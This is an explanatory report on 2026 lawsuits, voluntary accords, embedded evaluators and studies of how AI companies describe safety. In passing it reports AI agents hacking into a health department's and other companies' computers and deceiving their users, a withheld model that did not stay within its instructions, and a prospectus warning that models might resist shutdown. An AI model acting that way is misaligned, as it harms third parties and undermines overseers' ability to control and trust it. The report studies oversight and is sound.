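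The plaintiffs objected to rival companies agreeing among themselves to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal To Slow AI* (2026). They did not object to a company slowing down by its own choice, or to companies asking Congress or the White House for rules or an exemption. Their lawyer argued that AI could "quickly spin out of human control" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies governed its safety. So a suit on behalf of consumers who want better chatbots also accepts that AI might be very dangerous.

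To win, the plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, because American antitrust law doesn't forbid companies from independently doing the same thing. A few approving posts on X are weak evidence of one, and no company has announced a limit on its training that depends on what its rivals do. But the suit could still discourage cooperation, since a cautious lawyer would now advise executives not to discuss such limits. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for safety conversations. Altman replied that companies didn't need to wait for one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Companies don't need a waiver for embedded evaluators, which each can invite on its own, but it is much less clear that they can agree on joint limits on progress without one.

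### A withheld model and a voluntary accord

OpenAI's decision on 28 September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra was its most visible act of restraint. The model did not reliably stay within its instructions, a fault similar to the agents' behaviour that summer, and the incidents had made such faults harder to excuse. Critics could claim some credit for the attention to these faults, but the concerns that led to the delay came from inside OpenAI. The decision also matched Musk's version of restraint, in which a company withholds a product from the public without necessarily slowing its research.

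The next day, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other large developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes the accord as encouraging companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The accord did not commit anyone to a slower pace, and it adopted a weaker form of the first of Amodei's three steps, since an auditor who visits once a year could satisfy it.

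Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the federal agency that tests AI models, pointed out to the Associated Press that the companies weren't asking for more oversight from that agency. They planned to choose their own evaluators and set the terms. He now works at Transluce, one of the labs the companies might choose, so he was not speaking in his employer's commercial interest.

### How suits over children came to cover frontier models

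Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June, before the agent incidents. Prosecutors had reviewed ChatGPT logs from the man accused of a fatal shooting at Florida State University. Uthmeier accused OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing its dangers. His legal claims included deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance.

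On 28 September Uthmeier asked the court for a temporary order barring OpenAI from developing any new AI model without independent safeguards and approval. He also repeated his earlier, much narrower demands that OpenAI stop offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, stop calling it safe and stop using tricks to prolong conversations.

He could add this demand without a new law because the June complaint already accused OpenAI of misleading people about safety. If a chatbot that encourages self-harm counts as evidence for that claim, agents that break into a health department's computers might too. The motion also cites statements by OpenAI's leaders as evidence, arguing that they have asked the government to restrain them. It quotes Christiano, OpenAI's new nonprofit director, on "a meaningful risk" of losing control of AI irreversibly in the very near term. It also quotes Altman, who had told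 the UN Security Council that OpenAI should not train models without "an extremely strong case" that people could control them.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Faces Court Bid To Freeze ChatGPT Development* reports that Uthmeier invited Altman to join the request if he had meant what he said. OpenAI answered that it had already paused its most capable models and wanted rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". The objection is reasonable because freezing one developer would mostly help its competitors. An order also might not freeze OpenAI, because the law Uthmeier invoked provides for injunctions that apply within Florida.

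Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Their main complaint was again that ChatGPT harms young users and deceives everyone about its safety. They also want to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure those models are "aligned with human ...", according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). The Kansas filing, quoted in RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026), describes agents "hacking into other companies" and deceiving their users. Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, said the states would not "hold our breath" for a federal law, according to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*.

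A judge would struggle to apply the states' condition because there is no accepted test for whether a model shares human values. The judge would have to either ban the research in effect or rely on OpenAI's own tests. In its reply, reported in Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026), OpenAI discussed parental controls, break reminders and protections for teenagers, and offered to work with the states on industry-wide policies. It did not address self-improving models.

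### The nonprofits ask for a freeze

On 12 November, four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The plaintiffs were Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Alliance for Secure AI and Heat Initiative, which campaigns on children's safety online. They want an immediate order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model.

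| Plaintiff | Defendant | Request about new models | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | OpenAI and Altman | None without independent safeguards and approval | A state court may have no power over development elsewhere |
| Eight states | OpenAI | None that improve themselves unless they share human values | No accepted test exists |
| Four nonprofits | Five developers | None more capable than the current best | "More capable" needs a measure, and other developers could continue |

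The nonprofits rely on California's unfair competition law, which lets a court stop business practices that violate other laws. They argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance and endangering other people's computers. They also cite a California law that bars AI developers from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously, which matters for the agent incidents because no employee had ordered an attack. But private plaintiffs under the unfair competition law generally have to show that they lost money or property themselves, which is difficult when the main harm hasn't happened yet.

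Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the AI companies and people who have worked for them. The complaint cites warnings by Amodei and Musk, and a 10 November filing in which Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe. It also cites David Robinson, a former OpenAI safety official, who said after resigning that the risks were much larger than those of a nuclear power station melting down. The complaint calls the industry "insane", according to Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*.

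If courts accept executives' warnings about their own products as evidence that those products are unlawful, executives will have a reason to stop giving them, and the public would then know less about what developers expect. But a company that says its product might kill everyone can hardly expect a court to ignore that statement. A legal duty to report dangers would serve the public better, because companies would then also face a penalty for staying silent. California's SB 53 already requires developers to report serious incidents.

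By mid-November, no court had issued an order against AI development in any of these suits. The Florida motion was still pending, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

### The evaluators who have been let in

The companies have done more to keep their September promise on embedded evaluators than any of their others. By mid-October, six METR researchers had employee-level access at Anthropic. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* collects reactions from security specialists. John Strand, who owns a security company, called the access the best news he had seen all week. Jacob Krell, of Suzu Labs, welcomed it but thought six people could not audit a frontier developer. Anthropic had compared its evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, and Krell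 pointed out that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and a process backed by decades of experience.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a developer with which they have other significant business. By that standard Accenture is a poor choice, however good its staff are. METR doesn't have the same conflict. Anthropic has also discussed trials with nonprofits that would fund their own work.

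OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. A team of six from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and check four claims, including that training did not reward models for working against their developers and that OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. Apollo can publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

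However, Apollo cannot publish something it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI gives its evaluators the access "each evaluation needs", which is narrower than the employee-like access Altman promised. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi) calls the partners credible and the work valuable, but concludes that the arrangement does not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the pledge.

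Staff also need to feel free to talk to evaluators. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the company fired them over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI's account is right, the firings could make employees more careful about what they tell Apollo.

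### Faster development and a stock-market filing

Anthropic's own progress has sped up. METR published a separate study of the company on 5 November, for which Anthropic had supplied test scores for unreleased models and interviews with its researchers. METR compared progress in two periods, using an index that combines many tests of AI models into one score:

$\text{speed-up} = \dfrac{\text{average monthly gain since October 2025}}{\text{average monthly gain, March 2024 to October 2025}}$

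thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the answer was about 2, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3. METR thought that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration, and it saw nothing that would prevent more. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

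The study can't show whether Amodei's appeal failed, because most of its second period came before September. It does provide a baseline. If Anthropic slows down, a later study should find a lower figure.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He acknowledged that Anthropic had redacted a lot, and argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That is a good reason to withhold them, but it means outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on the most important question.

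Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay. The release was consistent with the essay, which had not asked anyone to stop releasing models. Launches are a poor measure of the pace of development. METR's data showed the acceleration clearly only when it included unreleased Anthropic models, so a company could withhold every new model and still be speeding up.

Anthropic's plans to list on the stock market suggest that slowing down would be expensive. Risks take up 93 of the 335 pages in its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes the prospectus's warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and its admission that models might "resist shutdown". New models could also arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate them properly. Companies routinely list every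 danger they can think of, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the length of the list is weak evidence of Anthropic's priorities.

Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the last quarter. Anthropic has also committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, nearly 13 times its annual revenue at the early 2026 rate. It told investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less careful rivals. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* interprets the filing as putting self-improving AI at the core of the business plan. On that reading, Anthropic promises evaluators but leaves any slowdown to the industry as a whole. Amodei had given self-improvement as the first reason to slow down.

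In November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI. He proposed principles for legislation and listed voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wanted these principles to be a minimum and opposed a federal law that would broadly override the states. Amodei also claimed that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Its refusal to drop two limits on military use is a good example. But thezvi objects that the company is still racing towards superintelligence, which encourages others to race too. OpenAI has postponed its own listing until 2027, so no comparable document shows what it would tell investors.

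### Does talk of extinction hide present harms?

Some critics think the autumn's warnings benefited the companies whether or not the danger was real. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that the discussion had returned to existential risk "while deprioritizing a number of other safety-critical risks that exist today", such as military systems that already help kill people. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thought safety could become a barrier to smaller competitors and make the largest companies look like the safest investment.

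Anthropic responded that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed to its paused training. These replies address the companies' sincerity but not Shoker's point about attention. Her example also fits Anthropic poorly, because the company lost Pentagon contracts after a public fight over surveillance and autonomous weapons.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examine the charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. It supposedly does so by attracting investment, letting executives dominate the debate and argue for self-regulation, and turning companies' and politicians' attention to the future. For each effect, the philosophers ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it and whether it distracts anyone from present harms. They find no evidence, for example, that such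 talk caused the boom in AI investment, and they attribute both the investment and the worry to the success of ChatGPT. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, but readers can check the argument for themselves.

Experiments can also test the claim about attention. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, published three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. In every group, people worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

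This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that one worry pushes another out of a person's mind. It doesn't settle whether one concern displaces another inside institutions, because newspapers have limited front-page space and safety teams have limited time for testing. Nobody has measured how AI companies divided their staff between these dangers in 2026. The lawsuits do show that the two concerns can reinforce each other. Attorneys general who began with children's safety added demands about self-improving AI, and Heat Initiative joined a suit about human extinction while continuing its work for children.

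Kokotajlo's complaint is almost the opposite of Shoker's. He believes the extinction risk is real, and told the Associated Press that the companies' talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect" the political will to address it. Two days later, the companies signed the accord, which committed them to outside auditors but gave no one the power to stop a training run.

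## What companies say and study: evidence from counting documents

A lawsuit or an open letter shows how a company describes a danger when under attack. To see how companies talk the rest of the time, researchers have collected hundreds or thousands of company documents and counted what they contain. Counting makes it harder to cherry-pick quotations. But few of these studies measure outside pressure, so they can show that a company's language or research changed, but not why.

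### Three ways to measure framing

The simplest method is to count keywords. A researcher lists the words of interest, groups variants such as "safe" and "safety", and has a program count them. Anyone can repeat the count, but it doesn't separate different meanings of the same word. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, found 143 uses of "policy" on OpenAI's website in 2017, and most had nothing to do with government. In reinforcement learning, which trains programs by trial and error, a policy is the rule a program uses to choose its next action. Keyword counts also miss subjects discussed in other words. For example, an article about suicidal users can be entirely about ethics without using the term.

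With topic clustering, researchers don't have to guess which words the documents use. A program converts short phrases into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and then groups the phrases that are close together. Using this method, Wilfley and colleagues found that safety, governance, security and transparency overlapped heavily on OpenAI's website but formed more distinct groups in its research papers. People still have to name the groups, and a promise to run safety tests may be put in the same group as a complaint that safety tests are a burden.

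The third method is to read the documents and label passages by hand. De, Lima and Zou (2026) did this in *What is Safety?* for 75 documents that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had published by July 2025. The companies described safety as a responsibility they shared with users and governments, but were vague about who would be accountable for actual harm. They supported some regulation, though Anthropic wanted it to be "as surgical as possible" and Google advised governments to be cautious about new liability rules. Counting the word "responsible" would have missed all this, because a company can use the word to accept a duty or to pass it to someone else.

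Reading is slow, however, so samples stay small. De and colleagues started from the top 25 search results for each company, so what they read depended partly on Google's ranking. They also did not test whether the companies' language had changed over time.

### A decade of OpenAI's language

Wilfley and colleagues conducted the fullest study of changes over time. They collected 424 articles from the news and research sections of OpenAI's website, covering December 2015 to July 2025. Sixteen of them, or 3.8 per cent, contained any form of the word "ethics", and 11 of those used it once. The article that used it most announced a new chief compliance officer whose previous job title at Uber included the word.

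| Word on OpenAI's website | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe, safety | 121 | 27 | 24 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| risk | 19 | 9 | 12 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| alignment | 5 | 4 | 4 | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| responsible | 8 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 50 | 28 | 37 |
| governance | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 18 | 5 |
| ethics | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

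The last row probably counts articles, while the others count mentions. It adds up to 16, the number of articles that contain "ethics", but five of them contain it two or three times, so there must be at least 21 mentions. On this reading, the table exaggerates the contrast between 687 and 7, but "ethics" still appeared at most 17 times in 2024, and "safe" and "safety" appeared at least 40 times as often.

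OpenAI's research papers used the word more. It appeared in 31 of the 180 publications that Wilfley and colleagues reviewed, or 17.2 per cent. Part of the difference may be due to length, because a long paper is more likely than a short web article to contain any given word. Academic readers may also expect papers to use it. Two of the three papers that used the word most had co-authors from outside OpenAI, and Wilfley and colleagues think such partnerships encourage companies to discuss ethics. All three papers date from 2018 to 2020.

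The labels on OpenAI's website are a poor guide to its priorities. In July 2025 the site had 52 research articles tagged "Ethics & Safety", but only seven of them mentioned ethics. OpenAI also relabelled at least one article after publishing it. "Planning for AGI and beyond", from February 2023, moved from "Safety & Alignment" to "Safety". A count of current labels therefore partly reflects how OpenAI now classifies its older articles.

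A bigger problem is that the table contains raw yearly totals, with no adjustment for how many articles OpenAI published or how long they were. Suppose a company publishes 20 articles of 500 words each in one year and mentions safety 50 times. Two years later it publishes 100 articles of 1,000 words and mentions safety 400 times. The fair comparison is a rate:

$\text{rate} = 1{,}000 \times \dfrac{\text{mentions}}{\text{total words published}}$

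In the first year the rate is $1{,}000 \times 50 / 10{,}000 = 5$, and in the later year it is $1{,}000 \times 400 / 100{,}000 = 4$. The number of mentions rose eightfold, but the company devoted a smaller share of its writing to safety.

OpenAI grew much larger after it released ChatGPT in November 2022 and presumably published more, which probably explains some of the tenfold rise in "safe" and "safety" between 2022 and 2024. The published totals aren't enough to work out how much. Comparing word counts within the same year avoids this problem, because extra articles inflate all the counts. In 2022, OpenAI's website used "alignment", the research term for making AI pursue the goals people intend, almost as often as "safe" and "safety". In 2024, it used "alignment" once for every 17 uses of the other two. Wilfley and colleagues argue that OpenAI absorbed ethics into a language of safety and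 alignment, but on the website only the use of "safe" and "safety" grew after 2022.

None of this identifies the cause. The sharpest rise came in 2023, which was ChatGPT's first full year on the market and also the year of the pause letter, the extinction-risk statement and the White House commitments. Yearly totals can't separate the effects of these events, and Wilfley and colleagues didn't measure pressure to compare it with the words.

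They also accuse OpenAI of "ethics washing", which usually means talking about ethics to look good without being bound by it. OpenAI is an odd example because it hardly uses the word "ethics". Talking about safety could serve the same purpose, and OpenAI dropped "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing for 2024, the year its website used such words most. But supporting the accusation would require comparing OpenAI's language with its practice, which Wilfley and colleagues leave to future work.

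### Which dangers get research

A company's papers are better evidence of its safety agenda than its vocabulary is, because research takes staff and money. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examines papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. With the help of an OpenAI model, the researchers classified 1,178 of these papers as safety and reliability research. The companies increasingly concentrated on pre-release work, namely training models to behave as intended and testing them.

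Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for areas where they considered deployed AI systems especially risky, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4 per cent of all the companies' generative AI papers matched. About 16 per cent concerned safety, so if all the matching papers were safety papers, they would make up about a quarter of the companies' safety research.

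The universities did only slightly better, at 6 per cent. The table shows papers on each subject as a share of each group's total output, after Strauss and colleagues adjusted for papers with authors from several institutions.

| Subject | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 5.9 | 14.8 |
| Misinformation | 5.2 | 14.8 |
| Finance | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| Accuracy, including made-up answers | 15.7 | 7.8 |
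| Behaviour, including flattery and persuasion | 3.9 | 4.5 |

Companies wrote about accuracy at twice the universities' rate, perhaps because customers won't pay for a chatbot that makes things up. They wrote much less about misinformation and medicine. The two groups wrote about behaviour at nearly the same rate, although the companies' figure rests on only six papers. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a philosophy that emphasises existential risk, but they test neither explanation. Commercial incentives can't easily explain why universities, which don't sell chatbots, also neglected behaviour. A better explanation for the universities, which Strauss and colleagues also raise, may be that outsiders can't see the records of how people use these products.

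None of the behavioural papers they found covered addiction or relationships with chatbots. Their search terms included "addictive" and "sycophancy" but not "dependence" or "loneliness", so they could have missed some. In March 2025, the last month they covered, MIT and OpenAI researchers published a four-week study of nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users, in which those who spent more time with the chatbot tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. The study came out a month before users complained about GPT-4o's flattery, but after Megan Garcia had sued Character.AI.

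Papers are also an incomplete record of what companies study. Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards, and they point to signs that companies are keeping more research private. A developer could add a test for emotional reliance to every launch, as OpenAI did in October 2025, without publishing a paper about it.

In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched for keywords on various dangers in system cards and other model documents from seven American and Chinese developers, covering 2022 to 2025. Discrimination and hate speech featured from the start, and cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction gained attention in the last two years. Addiction received very little attention, as did deskilling, the loss of abilities that people hand over to AI. Since any discussion of a danger counted, the results don't show whether a document mentioned it in passing or described a large testing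 programme.

Academic research followed a similar pattern. Chalkidis and Søgaard found that ten of roughly 18,000 papers at leading AI conferences in 2025 were about threats to thinking or mental health. Two concerned addiction and none concerned deskilling. In the same data, the number of safety papers more than tripled between 2022 and 2025, from about 600 to over 2,000, but their share of all papers rose only from 9 to 12 per cent.

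Priorities within safety research have also changed. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), work on understanding how models function fell from 55.9 per cent of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5 per cent in 2025, while work on attacking, defending and restricting models rose from 18 to 60 per cent. The study links this shift to the spread of chatbots, which gave researchers a new kind of product to test, so public alarm isn't needed to explain it.

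### Why some dangers are neglected

Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five reasons why developers and academics concentrate on some risks and neglect others:

1. *Regulation.* Companies give priority to risks that could get them into legal trouble.
2. *Profit.* They fix problems that make customers distrust or avoid a product, and have little reason to discourage heavy use.
3. *Visibility.* A violent image is easy to recognise, while a gradual loss of skill is not.
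4. *Ease.* Researchers prefer problems on which they can make quick progress.
5. *Industry influence.* Academics follow the companies, which have the money, computers and talent.

They acknowledge that the list relies heavily on their own perception and needs testing. Some of the reasons don't fit known cases well. Leading developers were testing whether their models could help with biological weapons in 2023, before any law required it, even though these tests are hard to run and their results are unclear. Sycophancy was fairly easy to measure, but OpenAI had no launch test for it before the flattering update. Profit is a better explanation for that omission than difficulty, because users seemed to like the flattery.

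Public concern is missing from the list. Chalkidis and Søgaard cite plenty of news coverage of people who rely too heavily on chatbots, but the subject hardly appeared in the developers' documents. This suggests that coverage alone wasn't enough to change the developers' agenda, although the study didn't measure how much coverage there was or when it appeared.

China may provide a test of whether regulation determines which harms developers study. Chalkidis and Søgaard note that Chinese rules from 2026 on human-like chatbots address harm to mental health, apparently with limits on how long people use them. If regulation is the reason, DeepSeek and Alibaba should start testing for addiction sooner than American developers that don't offer chatbots in China. If the American companies start at the same time, lawsuits or public concern would be more likely explanations.

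### How written commitments change

The closest thing to a study of several developers over time is Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026), which collected the public versions of 12 developers' frontier safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment.

Zhu also checked whether the company's own account of each revision, such as a list of changes or a blog post, would have alerted a reader:

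$\text{silent revision rate} = \dfrac{\text{material changes that the account does not identify}}{\text{all material changes}}$

The non-disclosure rate was 64 per cent, or 30 per cent if a vague reference to the right subject counts as disclosure. Companies failed to identify 70 per cent of the weakened commitments but only 52 per cent of the strengthened ones. Careless companies would presumably omit both kinds equally often, so the difference fits decoupling better. Practices vary widely between companies. Anthropic has published marked-up copies of its policy since version 2.2, which let readers see every edit, while xAI gave no account of any of its four revisions.

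One of Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding, and Zhu then reviewed about a third of the results individually. Repeated runs of the same model agreed closely, but the model could have made the same errors each time. A commitment that became stricter in one respect and looser in another counted as weakened, which raises the three-quarters figure.

Zhu did not test whether any campaign or scandal affected the revisions. Still, the direction of change fits poorly with the view that growing public concern steadily makes companies' rules stricter. Governments persuaded many developers to publish a framework after the Seoul summit. It may be easier to get a company to publish a promise than to keep the company from loosening it later, when fewer people are watching.

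Comparing companies' conduct is harder because much of it is private. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which scored the White House signatories, gave Anthropic no credit for empowering its trust and safety team because the researchers found no relevant evidence. Anthropic may have empowered the team without announcing it. The study also scored companies only once, so it can't show whether they improved after making their commitments.

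### What listed companies tell investors

Companies that don't develop AI have also begun to mention its risks more often. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 annual filings by over 7,000 listed American companies, including banks, airlines and drug makers. The share of filings that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4 per cent for 2020 to 43 per cent for 2024, with a sevenfold increase after 2022. Unlike the counts for OpenAI, these figures are shares of all filings, so a change in the number of companies doesn't distort them.

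American law requires these filings to describe the main risks to the company, which aren't necessarily risks to the public. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read 444 sentences from 50 companies and found that most concerned legal trouble or competition. None mentioned job losses caused by AI, environmental damage or dangerous capabilities. The ten largest technology companies tended to blame wider harms on other people's misuse of AI, much as X at first blamed its users for the pictures Grok made.

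In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) found a similar rise in the annual reports of 1,362 British companies. They used an AI model to judge whether each disclosure had any substance. A disclosure qualified if the company gave its budget and deadline for bringing particular systems into line with the EU's AI Act, but not if it wrote only that AI regulation might affect its compliance duties.

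| Year of publication | British reports that mention AI risk | Reports with a substantive account of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| 2023 | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| 2024 | 30.4% | 3.3% |
| 2025 | 41.2% | 4.3% |

Of the 339 reports from early 2026, 66.4 per cent mentioned AI risk, but companies that report early in the year may not be typical. The model flagged only seven of 9,821 reports as describing harm that AI had already caused, and when Jaworski and Sutton read the passages, they found that only four of the seven did.

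Companies may be vague because their boards don't yet understand the risks, want to show regulators that they are paying attention, or fear that a specific admission will help someone sue them. Jaworski and Sutton can't tell these explanations apart, because an annual report shows what a company chose to disclose and not how it manages AI.

Rules seem to make some difference to how much companies write. In 2025, 57.8 per cent of reports from London's main market mentioned AI risk, compared with 6.4 per cent from AIM, a market for smaller companies with lighter requirements. Company size could account for part of that gap. Research reviewed by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also found that American companies wrote more about cybersecurity after regulators issued guidance, though scholars disagree about whether the extra text was informative.

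These studies are most useful as a baseline for comparison with AI developers. Mentions of AI risk multiplied after 2022 at thousands of companies, presumably few of which had faced a campaign about AI. A developer that wrote more about risk in the same years may have been following the general trend.

### How to separate pressure from growth

There seems to be no published study that tests AI developers' wording before and after a dated scandal. But researchers have used suitable methods on other texts. *Did ChatGPT or Copilot use alter the style of internet news headlines?* (2025) uses an interrupted time series, which checks whether a measurement jumps or changes direction at a known date. In its basic form:

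$y_t = a + bt + cD_t + dD_t(t - t_0)$

For an AI developer, $y_t$ could be the number of times it mentions emotional reliance per 1,000 words in month $t$. The event happens in month $t_0$, and $D_t$ is 0 before it and 1 from then on. The existing trend is $b$, the immediate jump is $c$ and the change in the trend afterwards is $d$. If the developer was already writing more about emotional reliance each month, $b$ accounts for that increase, so it isn't attributed to the event. A jump followed by a decline would suggest that the developer lost interest once the publicity faded.

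The measurement has to be a rate or a share. *Large Language Lovers* (2026), for example, studies an online forum for people with AI partners before and after OpenAI released GPT-5. It measures the proportion of each day's posts on a topic, so that a rise in total posts isn't mistaken for a change in what people discuss.

A comparison group helps rule out general trends. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) compares countries where the petition site Change.org had introduced an AI writing tool with countries that were still waiting for it. The wording of petitions differed between them only while some had the tool and others didn't. Other AI developers would make a poor comparison group because a scandal at one alarms the rest, but a researcher could compare two dangers within the same company. The effect would be the change in the rate of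 mentions for the danger in the scandal, minus the change for an unrelated danger.

Suppose a developer's mentions of emotional reliance rise from 1 to 6 per 10,000 words after a lawsuit, while its mentions of cyberattacks rise from 4 to 6. The estimated effect of the lawsuit is $5 - 2 = 3$ mentions per 10,000 words. Using rates adjusts for growth in how much the developer publishes, and subtracting the change for cyberattacks adjusts for the general rise in discussion of safety. But a company might cut its discussion of cyberattacks to make room for the new subject, which would inflate the estimate, so researchers should report both changes.

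The choice of event matters as much as the formula. The complaints about GPT-4o in April 2025 would be a good choice because they were sudden and concerned one danger at one company. The pause letter would be less useful, since OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier and had reason to write about safety anyway. New laws are difficult to use because companies can see them coming and change their documents in advance.

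A stronger test would also measure how intense the pressure was. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) tracks the number of Reddit posts about harm from AI and their share of all posts collected. Complaints about employers adopting AI too early grew steadily, while posts from people grieving for a discontinued AI companion came in bursts. If developers respond to complaints, their documents should change after the bursts, and change more after the larger ones. Reddit users aren't typical of the public, so news coverage and lawsuits would be useful additional measures.

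Anyone who tests enough words and dates will find an apparent effect by chance. The headline study ran 350 regressions, and at the usual 5 per cent threshold about 17 of them would show an effect on any one measure even if nothing had changed. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) corrects for this problem and finds no statistically significant change in reported risk after any of 17 events in the history of self-driving cars, including fatal crashes and new regulations. The events may have had effects that the study missed, because each comparison covered only six months on either side. Still, the result is a reason for researchers to commit to their event and list of words before they look at the data.

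System cards would be the best documents to use, because developers publish them with new models and they serve the same purpose each time. But even a busy developer may not publish enough of them in a year to reveal a modest change. Researchers would need to save each card on the day it appears, because Zhu found nine safety documents that companies had replaced under the same web address or version label. They should also read each card to see whether it reports a test or only mentions the danger, since a developer can write about emotional reliance in every card without measuring it.
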